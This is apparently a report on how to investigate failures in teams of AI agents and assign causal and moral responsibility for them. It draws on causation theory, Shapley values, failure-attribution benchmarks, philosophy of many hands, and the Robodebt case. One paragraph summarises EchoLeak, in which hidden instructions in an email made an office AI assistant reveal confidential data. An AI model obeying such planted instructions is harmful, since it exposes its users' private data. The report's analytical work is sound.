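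High agreement among analysts can also be misleading. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an example from other researchers in which the same self-driving vehicle had two accidents, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Analysts could easily agree to file both as collisions with the same technical cause, and so miss what they could learn from each.

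A similar caution applies to catalogues of AI failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events involving AI agents and labels their causes and outcomes. A second person checked the labels on every record, which helps catch errors but is a weaker test than labelling the records again without seeing the first labels. Harm occurred in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which an agent based on generative AI acted. Kumar and colleagues warn that this figure reflects which events they collected, not how risky agents are in use.

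### What changes when the controller is an AI agent?

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for individual AI agents that sorts possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
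- Contextual factors come from a particular task, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or poor information.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

In the backup example, the delay in the log and the unclear meaning of "done" were contextual factors. C made an error of understanding because it drew a conclusion from too little information. If the software around C had removed a warning from B's note before C saw it, the removal would be a system factor, and an investigator who read only C's message would wrongly blame C.

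The framework lists the evidence needed to test such explanations. Developers and the companies that use their agents should keep the agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning, a history of changes to the system, and records of what each tool did and returned. Investigators also need the agent's exact version and settings to rerun it under the original conditions.

Outsiders had no such records for EchoLeak, a flaw researchers discovered in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. The public descriptions do not show whether the assistant mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, so outsiders could not fully judge whether Microsoft's fix dealt with the cause.

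Ezell and colleagues describe incidents as resulting from a "chain of causes", with the agent's error closest to the harm. An investigator could therefore stop at the agent, just as earlier investigators stopped at the pilots. The framework also focuses on one agent at a time. For a team like A, B and C, it would work best as part of a CAST analysis. The logs would show what each agent knew, and the control structure would show what it should have been told.

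Those logs may not last long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements under which the developer normally stored nothing. If a customer asked for one of the 60 missing records three months after the backup, the company might have only its own files to investigate with. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do work where failures are more likely or more serious, which would surely include deleting customer records.

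## Can each part's share of responsibility be calculated?

Leveson's method explains an accident without measuring how much each part contributed. A company that has lost 60 records may still want figures, because it has to decide which agent to repair first and may have to divide a bill among several suppliers. Theories of causation offer ways to calculate them, and since 2025 researchers have also built programs that analyze an agent team's logs and identify the agent at fault. The arithmetic is easy for a small pipeline, but it is hard to choose what to count as a possible cause.

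### What makes something a cause

The simplest test is counterfactual. An event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The operator would not have deleted the originals without C's message, so the message was a cause of the loss.

This test fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm without the first. Suppose another agent, D, read the same two notes and sent the operator the same assurance a minute after C. The operator had already acted on C's message, but would otherwise have acted on D's. The company would have lost the records with or without C's message, so under the simple test C's message did not cause the loss, even though the operator acted on it.

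The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more careful test. The analyst first builds a model, which consists of variables for the things that could have gone differently and equations for how each depends on the others. Roughly, an event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of setting the other variables that makes the outcome depend on the event. These settings must not prevent the outcome by themselves while the event still happens.
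3. No part of the event is superfluous.

C's message meets the second condition because the deletion depends on it if D stays silent, but D's message doesn't meet the condition, provided the model records whose message the operator acted on. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern analyse the same pattern with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. If the model leaves out whose rock hit the bottle, both throws count as causes.

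The verdict therefore depends on the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can argue about which model describes the world better. It also means that a log alone is not enough to determine what caused an accident.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, an event either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern add a degree. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome turned on this component alone. The component's degree of responsibility is

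1/(k + 1),

or zero if it was not a cause. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1.

In the backup example, A could have written "accepted", B could have waited an hour before reading the log, and C or the operator could have asked for a count. If each of these actions alone would have stopped the deletion, nothing else would have had to change, so k is 0 and each of the four omissions has a degree of 1. The failed writes have a degree of 1 for the same reason. These degrees add up to 5, so they aren't shares of a whole.

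Now suppose that five AI reviewers all approve the deletion and three approvals are enough. Two others would have to refuse before one reviewer's vote made the difference, so k is 2 and each reviewer has a degree of 1/3. If the company had appointed seven reviewers, with three approvals still enough, and all had approved, each would have a degree of 1/5, although none of them would have been any more careful. A manager could lower every reviewer's degree by appointing more reviewers.

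A low degree of responsibility is good when the company wants the outcome. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If all four checks in the backup had taken place, each would have had a degree of 1/4 for the survival of the records, and any three could have failed without the records being lost.

Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. This supports the degree's ranking of the parts more than its exact fractions.

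### Degrees of blame

Calculating a degree of responsibility assumes that the facts are known, but C did not know them when it wrote its message. Chockler and Halpern define a component's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should expect to bear, given what it believed before it acted. To calculate it, the analyst lists the situations the component considered possible, works out its degree of responsibility in each, and averages these degrees, weighting each by how likely the component thought that situation was.

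Suppose C was 95% confident that "done" meant the copies existed and gave a 5% chance to its meaning only that the service had accepted the requests. In the first situation there is no loss, so C's degree is 0. In the second, assume that some copies fail and the operator relies on C, so its degree is 1. C's blame is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

An investigator might argue that if half of the storage services C works with only queue requests, C should have given the second meaning a 50% chance. Its blame would then rise to 0.5. If C should also have expected only one queued backup in five to lose anything, its blame would fall to 0.1, even though the accident is the same in all three calculations.

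Chockler and Halpern give a similar example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A doctor who had never heard of the danger has a blame of 0 by their own beliefs. A lawyer could reply that the danger is well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure, which would make the blame high. Both standards have been considered relevant in legal theories, as has what the person believed after the event. Using beliefs from after the event is risky for accident investigation, because C would be almost certain of its mistake once it heard about the 60 records.

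A person can have some blame for an outcome but no responsibility for it. In another of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each marksman has a blame of 1/10 if they thought all the rifles were equally likely to be loaded.

The measure also assigns less blame to a reviewer who expects a deletion to be approved without their vote. A reviewer who approves a deletion they think has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and who expects all four colleagues to approve it, has a blame of about 0.03. If the reviewer expects exactly two colleagues to approve, the figure is 0.1, because the reviewer's own vote would be decisive. Many people would blame the reviewer equally in both cases.

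Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, and say that both seem necessary for moral questions. The figures also do not depend on the stakes. C's blame would be 0.05 whether the records were irreplaceable or worthless, so a reader cannot tell from that figure whether C should have checked.

### Dividing a fixed total

Dividing a bill requires shares that add up to the whole. The usual tool for calculating them is the Shapley value, from game theory. The analyst adds the components one at a time, notes how much each changes the result, and averages each component's changes over every possible order.

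The backup loss occurs only when all four omissions are present, so the last one added triggers it. Each omission comes last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/4. If the loss cost $60,000, each omission would account for $15,000. The five reviewers would get 1/5 each.

In these cases the components are interchangeable, so both methods treat them equally. The methods give different results in a third case, in which the storage service has no way to count its copies. Preventing the loss would then have required the service's engineers to add a count and either C or the operator to ask for it.

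| Case | Component | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one check would have prevented the loss | Each of four omissions | 1 | 1/4 |
| Five approvals, three needed | Each reviewer | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| A count had to exist and someone had to ask | Service's engineers | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A count had to exist and someone had to ask | C and the operator, each | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The engineers have the same degree of responsibility as C and the operator, because each could have prevented the loss only if one other party had also acted. But the loss could not have been prevented without the engineers, whereas either C or the operator could have been the other party. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses a three-player example with this structure to show that the degree of responsibility ignores this difference, which the Shapley value reflects.

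Shapley values also have a weakness, because they depend on how many omissions the analyst lists. If the analyst adds a fifth whose avoidance would also have prevented the loss, such as the designer's failure to require a count, everyone's share falls from 1/4 to 1/5, while the degrees of responsibility stay at 1. A supplier who wants to pay less therefore has a reason to list more omissions.

The degree of responsibility is better for deciding what to repair, since a degree of 1 means that changing that part alone would have prevented the harm. Shapley values are better for dividing costs, provided that everyone first agrees on the list of parts.

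### Programs that look for the faulty agent

Somebody has to build a model of the accident before making these calculations, so developers with thousands of failed runs would prefer a program that reads the record and finds the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of AI agents that were trying to answer questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made its decisive error.

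An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several errors qualify, the earliest is the right answer. This definition is close to requiring a degree of responsibility of 1, plus a tie-breaking rule.

The researchers then asked language models to identify the agent and step that the experts had labelled. They tried showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking which half contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The experts themselves were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels.

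Later methods do considerably better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, first filter the log with DuoTrace, a program that has learned what successful runs look like. It keeps the most unusual fifth of the steps and those directly connected to them, and another method then chooses among these. The best combination found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 50.0%. Filtering raised GPT-5's accuracy in finding the right step from 16.3%, hardly more than the best method of 2025, to 29.9%.

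Results on other benchmarks vary enormously:

| Benchmark | Where the failures came from | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Ordinary failed runs | Best original method, 2025 | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Ordinary failed runs | DuoTrace with a second method, 2026 | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | Ordinary failed runs | Rerunning the system to test suspects, 2026 | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | Ordinary failed runs | RecordRoute, 2026 | 27.1% |
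| TracerTraj | Automatically labelled runs | ASCon, 2026 | 63.3% |
| Who&When Pro | Errors planted by researchers | RecordRoute, 2026 | 90.9% |

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also named the right agent in 81.0% of the TracerTraj failures. In *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), results depended heavily on the test. Its program learns from the wording of labelled records which one is likely to contain the error. The program found planted errors more than three times as often as natural ones. Planted errors may leave recognisable traces in the text. The planted set also had about six candidate records per failure, compared with 27 in the natural set, and far more examples to learn from. A company should expect results closer to those for natural failures.

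In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the TraceElephant benchmark because Who&When records what the agents wrote but not what they were given to read. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. On TraceElephant, one method found 30% of the decisive steps with complete records and 17% without the agents' inputs and the system descriptions. Someone investigating the backup could likewise misjudge C without seeing the two notes C had read.

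### Which answer counts as right?

Accuracy can be scored only if each failure has a correct answer, and the benchmarks use different rules for choosing it. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent is responsible because its error came earlier. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because they don't consider a mistake decisive while another agent still has the job of catching it.

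The two rules assign the backup failure to different parts. If A had written "accepted", the operator would have kept the originals, so A's "done" is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the records. But if C's job included verifying the notes, the TraceElephant rule assigns the failure to C. Both omissions have a degree of responsibility of 1, so the causal facts do not favour either answer. An annotator using the first rule might refuse to call A's note a mistake, because it was true and A had done its job, and would then label B or C instead.

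*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) found that in 58.7% of the Who&When failures, an agent assigned to check or supervise stayed silent through the decisive error, but a different agent was labelled as responsible. A program that named the silent checker in those cases would be scored as wrong, even though a developer might learn more from its answer.

Experts also disagree when nobody imposes a rule. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three specialists, and 56.1% were marked by just one. They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Some of the disagreement probably also reflects how strict each specialist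 was, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. Chen and colleagues asked for a single answer and got better agreement, with scores of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

In and colleagues replace the single answer with a ranking of steps by how many specialists marked them. Language models reproduced these rankings far better than chance, and combining models from different companies improved the results. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated the models, which is only partly fair because a ranking gives credit for near misses. Their result does not show that the models could find the earliest decisive error, but it does cast doubt on whether benchmarks should ask for it.

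Even the counterfactual part of the labels rests on judgment. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to assess whether correcting a suspected step would have rescued the run, instead of rerunning the system. According to the paper, experts labelled Who&When the same way. Rerunning is slower, but in TraceElephant it raised the share of steps found from 30.3% to 33.3%.

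### When the fault lies between two agents

More seriously, most of these benchmarks require the answer to be an agent, a step or both. The central fault in the backup was that nobody had defined "done", and an honest replacement for A might well have used the same word.

Halpern explains why no method can find a cause that its model leaves out. If a model of someone's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, an analyst using it cannot conclude that smoking was a cause. Likewise, an attribution program that chooses among A, B and C cannot identify the missing definition as a cause. If the analyst adds a variable for whether the interface contract defined "done" as "a readable copy exists", and assumes that A would have followed that definition, the missing definition also gets a degree of 1.

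Recent methods make more use of handoffs but still give the same kind of answer. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the team's final result and traces backwards through the messages that contributed to it. It finds more of the decisive steps than the best competing method while reading and writing 66–90% less text. But it uses the handoffs only as evidence, and its output is still one step and the agent that took it.

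In the backup case there is an agent to name, because the pipeline's designer could have defined the word. A defender of these benchmarks could argue that such an agent always exists, since somebody either writes the interface contract or fails to write it. But the designer does not appear in the log, and an attribution program may leave out a party that did nothing. Du and Chen tested this with simulated accidents in which a robot struck a worker because nobody had issued a required order to halt. Language models blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the researchers listed the party that had failed to give the order as a candidate.

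A better defence is that a label can be useful without being complete. The label "A, at the step where it wrote 'done'" would lead a sensible developer to the right handoff. The danger is that the developer retrains A, sees the next backup succeed because no writes happen to fail, and stops investigating.

Some failures have no decisive step. If the five reviewers vote without seeing one another's answers, correcting any one vote still leaves four approvals, and the unsafe deletion goes ahead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and holds that only the participating agents together can be its cause. The degree of responsibility can still give each reviewer 1/3, but a program that must name one decisive error cannot give a correct answer. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes another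 difficult class of failure, in which the surrounding software prevents a correct agent from producing a correct result.

### Methods that allow several causes

Du and Chen apply degrees of responsibility directly to AI agents. Their system, Audita, keeps a signed record of every message, discards commands that did not affect the outcome, and calculates a degree for each remaining party. It then reruns the events to confirm that removing the cause would have made the harm less likely. Its report gives separate findings on whether a party had a duty, whether it broke that duty, and whether the breach contributed to the harm.

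They tried it on a team that solved mathematics problems, in which three solvers proposed answers and a fourth agent combined them. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the combining agent were responsible. This is partly because they had given the combining agent a duty that, if met, would have prevented most failures. When they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard for duties, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. So the company has to decide what duties each agent has to the others before any program can calculate which agents failed to meet them.

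Audita can also conclude that nobody was at fault. In simulated accidents without a culprit, it named nobody, while a language model acting as judge named someone every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, and current models may make this mistake less often.

Honest mistakes limit what any such system can do. Du and Chen proved that if agents who meet their duties can still make errors, no standard based only on an agent's own messages and what it received can both clear every agent who met its duties and catch every agent whose wrong output caused the harm. In the backup case, a standard that required C only to summarise its notes faithfully would clear C, while one that condemned C whenever its summary proved false would also condemn careful agents who had bad luck.

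Other researchers have widened the list of possible answers:

- Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, first ask whether each type of error occurred anywhere in the run and only then which agents were responsible, so one failure can have several causes. This helps with errors that are visible only across several agents' messages.
- *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) has a category for contracts that is separate from the one for agents, and lets a reviewer list a primary cause and contributing ones.
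- *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) tells people who classify failures to record "multiple" when several independent causes were all necessary and none came from an earlier one, and "undetermined" when they cannot establish the order.

These schemes let an investigator record that the contract was at fault, but not how much it mattered. To find that out, someone has to change the contract and see what happens. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, recommends replaying a failure while separately varying the model, its instructions, and the contract with its tools. If the replays cannot isolate a cause, the failure stays labelled "multi-cause" or "unknown". This caution matters because developers who blame the model for a broken tool may train the model to work around the tool instead of fixing it.

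The company could use such replays to calculate a share for the contract as well as for C. Imagine that it runs the backup 100 times under each of four conditions, always with some failing writes, and counts the false assurances:

| | C unchanged | C replaced by a better model |
|---|---|---|
| **"Done" undefined** | 40 | 20 |
| **"Done" means a readable copy exists** | 5 | 2 |

The better model prevents 20 false assurances if the company introduces it first, but only 3 if the definition is already in place. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 11.5. The definition prevents 35 if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 26.5. The two values add up to the 38 false assurances that the changes prevent together, and the definition accounts for about 70% of that total.

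These numbers are invented, and real ones would depend on the replacements. A still better model might ask for a count every time and get most of the credit, while a vague definition might not help at all. The calculation compares two repairs the company could make, which is usually the comparison the company needs. It gives no reason to think that whoever forgot to define a word should pay 70% of the $60,000.

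## Who is morally responsible when no one lied?

We can know how much a missing definition contributed to the lost records without knowing whether anyone did wrong by leaving it out. A, B and C did their jobs as they understood them, and the operator relied on a clear assurance. Some philosophers think responsibility can disappear in a case like this, while others think it only becomes hard to find.

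### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. The person in charge may have had no part in the error, and blaming the whole organisation treats its careful and careless members alike.

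Thompson prefers to judge each person separately. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004), he holds people responsible for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. One official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation. An engineer could therefore deserve most of the blame for the lost records without owing most of the $60,000.

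*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) limits the excuse of ignorance, which nearly everyone in the backup example seems to have. Executives do not have to foresee the particular mistake that a particular subordinate will make, but some kinds of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. A slow log is a fault of this kind, so the pipeline's designer has a weak excuse.

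Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but investigators may well be able to name the people who skipped the usual precautions at the well. Similarly, "Who let a deletion depend on a message that nobody had checked?" is easier to answer than "Who lost the 60 records?"

Even then, Thompson accepts that the harm may exceed what the individuals can fairly be blamed for. It would be odd to expect blame to match harm, since the same careless omission can lose one record or a million, and the difference is partly luck.

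### Machines that nobody fully controls

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn create a deeper problem. The argument starts from the usual conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

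A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building controlled those settings. Matthias concluded that nobody can justly be held responsible, and thought society would not give up such machines to avoid the problem.

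The argument moves too quickly from one unpredictable error to errors in general. A manufacturer may be unable to predict which passenger a lift will strand but still know that it will strand some. Matthias replied that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, does not guarantee that a given lift will make no mistake. That is true, but somebody who knows the statistic still decides what the machine may do without a check. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers.

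The concession matters a good deal for AI agents because developers do publish warnings, such as Anthropic's about a model that relays subagents' claims unchecked. A company that lets such a model's message trigger a deletion cannot call the resulting error unforeseeable. Learning also did not cause the loss of the records, since a fixed script that joined A's note to B's would have misled the operator too.

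Matthias is right, though, that replacing three clerks with A, B and C removes three people who might have been at fault, and that whoever made the change becomes responsible for what the clerks should have noticed.

### The nearest human

When responsibility is unclear, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. But while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of a human who had little control over it.

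Elish's first example is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A later Associated Press story mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often poorly designed. Elish accepts that the operators made damaging decisions, but stresses that other people had designed their instruments.

The crumple zone concept is a warning, but it does not measure how much blame is too much. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US safety investigators criticised Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, but also found that the driver had been looking at a phone. The case looks like a textbook crumple zone, though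 a person can absorb other people's blame and still deserve some of their own.

If the backup company disciplined the operator, who had only C's report to go on, and kept the pipeline, it would be using the operator as a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for the system's failure. A company can use an AI agent the same way. "The model hallucinated" is a convenient explanation because C cannot object and the explanation leaves out whoever designed C's inputs.

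### When a group decision leaves nobody responsible

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, ask whether better rules for making decisions could prevent these problems. In their account, a person is responsible for a feature of an outcome under three conditions:

- The person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- The person's action was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the feature.
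- The person could have done something that seemed less likely to contribute to it.

A responsibility void occurs when an outcome has a feature for which nobody is responsible. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had a choice that would have made it less likely.

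Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee ties between three candidates, and the chair's vote gives the job to Ben, a theorist. A member who voted for Alice, another theorist, is responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not of a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie, who is not a theorist.

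Braham and van Hees prove that every procedure without a dictator has at least one possible run that contains a void or fragmentation. A dictator is one person who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do. Braham and van Hees assume a finite number of possible outcomes, at least three, and count any set of them as a feature, except the empty set and the set of all outcomes. They also assume that only individuals can be responsible and that every available alternative is reasonable. The result holds whatever chances people assign to one another's choices.

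This does not mean every run goes wrong. Suppose three managers vote on what happens to the original records. The company keeps the records if anyone votes to keep them, archives them if no one votes to keep them but someone votes to archive them, and deletes them only if all three vote for deletion. (This is an abstract example from the paper with the backup's details added.) If each manager is sure that the others will vote for deletion, and all three do, then all three are responsible for every feature of the result. But if one of them unexpectedly votes to keep the records, that manager is responsible for every feature, while the other two are responsible only for the company not archiving them.

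The theorem would matter less if the voids concerned only trivial features, such as whether the new employee is bald. Braham and van Hees reply that their proof does not depend on every feature, but they leave open which ones it does depend on. They prefer fragmentation to voids, which seems right for a pipeline. One engineer can be responsible for leaving "done" undefined and another for leaving a queue unmonitored, without anyone having to be responsible for everything.

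Two kinds of void they discuss are close to the cases in this report. An "epistemic" void occurs when everyone has a false but justified belief and rules out the truth entirely. The lost records would be such a void only if the operator and the pipeline's designer were both justified in ruling out a failed copy, which would be hard to justify for anyone who has worked with storage systems.

The other kind of responsibility void arises when everyone is honest. In the discursive dilemma, honest majority votes on separate questions add up to a conclusion the voters reject. Philip Pettit argued that none of the voters is responsible for that conclusion. Braham and van Hees answer that any of them could have voted tactically, so a void exists only if morality forbids tactical voting. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) they had already called such claims of missing responsibility too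 quick. But a company that trains its AI reviewers never to misreport a judgment has deliberately prevented them from voting tactically. The responsibility then falls on whoever chose to combine their answers that way.

### Can the organisation itself be answerable?

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy at every level, but no individual was legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) uses the case to restate List and Pettit's argument that the company was responsible in its own right.

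An agent, in List's sense, has some representation of how things are, has goals, and acts on both. List grants that even a thermostat meets this definition. Economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents of this kind, so List thinks we have good reason to believe that they are. To be morally responsible, an agent must also be able to make moral judgments and act on them, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control its own choices. A company can meet these conditions if its board and procedures allow it to consider whether a plan is wrong and to stop it.

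A, B and C probably do not form a responsible group by this standard. They pursued a goal together, but they had no procedure for considering whether deletion was acceptable and no count of the copies, though the company that ran them could have had both.

Members need not inherit all of a group's responsibility, even though the group can act only through them. List compares members to parts of a brain. A person's visual cortex contributes to what the person does, but the person is the one who acts. The comparison is imperfect, because an employee can recognise that a plan is wrong and refuse to carry it out, which a visual cortex cannot. It also does not settle whether any responsibility is left over once each member has answered for their own part. List admits that our dislike of responsibility gaps does not prove that groups fill them.

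Thompson's objection is more practical. An organisation's members bear its penalties anyway, and if nobody else is held responsible, those who raised concerns suffer as much as those who ignored them. Thompson does not oppose penalising organisations, only penalising them alone. List would agree, since individuals can also be held responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, for authorising them and for designing the organisation. List also suggests that society could refuse a licence to powerful organisations that lack the procedures for responsible choice, which might have prevented the ferry company from ever sailing.

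### Can a group lie when no member does?

If a company can have beliefs, it can presumably lie. In *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, Hormio (2022) quotes the leading definition, by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey: a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive about it. A group believes something if a significant percentage of its "operative members", those with authority over the matter, believe it, and their reasons are not seriously incoherent when taken together.

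Lackey ties a group's belief to what its members think so that a group can't acquire a belief just by voting for it. Suppose a tobacco company's directors all know that smoking causes cancer but vote to adopt the opposite as the company's position. If a vote were enough to create a group belief, the company would sincerely believe that smoking is safe.

On this definition, a group can lie even if no member does. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska 2023) describes a journalist asking a drug company's spokesperson whether a pill is still safe when crushed. The spokesperson guesses that it is and says so. The directors know from confidential tests that it isn't. The spokesperson speaks honestly, and the directors say nothing. If the directors had kept the spokesperson uninformed so that the public would hear a sincere falsehood, the company would have lied.

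Hyska's objection concerns a schemer who works alone. Suppose one executive keeps the spokesperson ignorant of the tests and the directors ignorant of the press conference. On many accounts, a group intends something only if most of its members do, so the executive's scheme ensures that the company does not intend to deceive and therefore does not lie. Lackey could avoid this result by letting a group intend what almost none of its members intend, but that is hard to reconcile with Lackey's own principle for deciding when a group's states can be independent of its members'.

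A group lie in Lackey's sense requires members who disbelieve the statement, and the backup company had none. Its staff may have known that the log ran late, but that is different from believing that copies were missing. The company therefore did not lie, though it told itself something false, perhaps negligently.

Hormio offers a more demanding test of honesty for organisations that claim expertise. An organisation's statement must not contradict what the organisation already knows, or what its relevant specialists believe, unless the organisation can give a coherent reason for the change. The organisation must also have gathered its evidence in good faith. These conditions are easier to check from documents than intentions are.

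### Robodebt

From 2015 until late 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. Payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave totals for much longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread those totals evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. If someone could not explain the difference, the Department of Human Services treated the average as their actual income and demanded repayment. Staff had previously done much more of the checking themselves, for example by asking employers.

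In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and every dollar above that reduces the payment by 50 cents. Ana has no work for 13 fortnights, reports this truthfully and receives $500 each fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her record for the year correctly shows earnings of $26,000.

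Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight. With that income her payment should have been

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50.

The scheme concludes that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850. She owes nothing. Two other people with the same annual record, who also claimed for the first 13 fortnights but reported no earnings, show why the record cannot settle the matter:

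| When the $26,000 was earned | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: only after she stopped claiming | $0 | $5,850 |
| Ben: evenly through the year | $5,850 | $5,850 |
| Cal: only while claiming | $6,500 | $5,850 |

The same kind of failed implication misled the operators at Three Mile Island. The annual total implies the fortnightly figure only if income was steady, and people who need welfare for part of a year are especially unlikely to have steady income. The department also left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

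In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement over the scheme. According to its judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunds. After a Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants went back to court. In September 2025 the Attorney-General announced a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, subject to the court's approval.

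### Who chose the inference, and who ignored the warnings?

Anyone looking only at the demand letters could have concluded that nobody was to blame. The tax records were accurate, the software divided correctly, and many of the staff who handled the letters had no say in the method. The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, looked further up. Its report of July 2023 traces a series of warnings about whether averaging was legal:

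| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 indicated that no new legislation was necessary |
| From March 2017 | A member of the tribunal that heard appeals ruled that averaging did not prove a debt | The government neither appealed nor changed the method |
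| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice reached a similar conclusion | The Department of Social Services never had the draft finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found no proper legal basis for such debts | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

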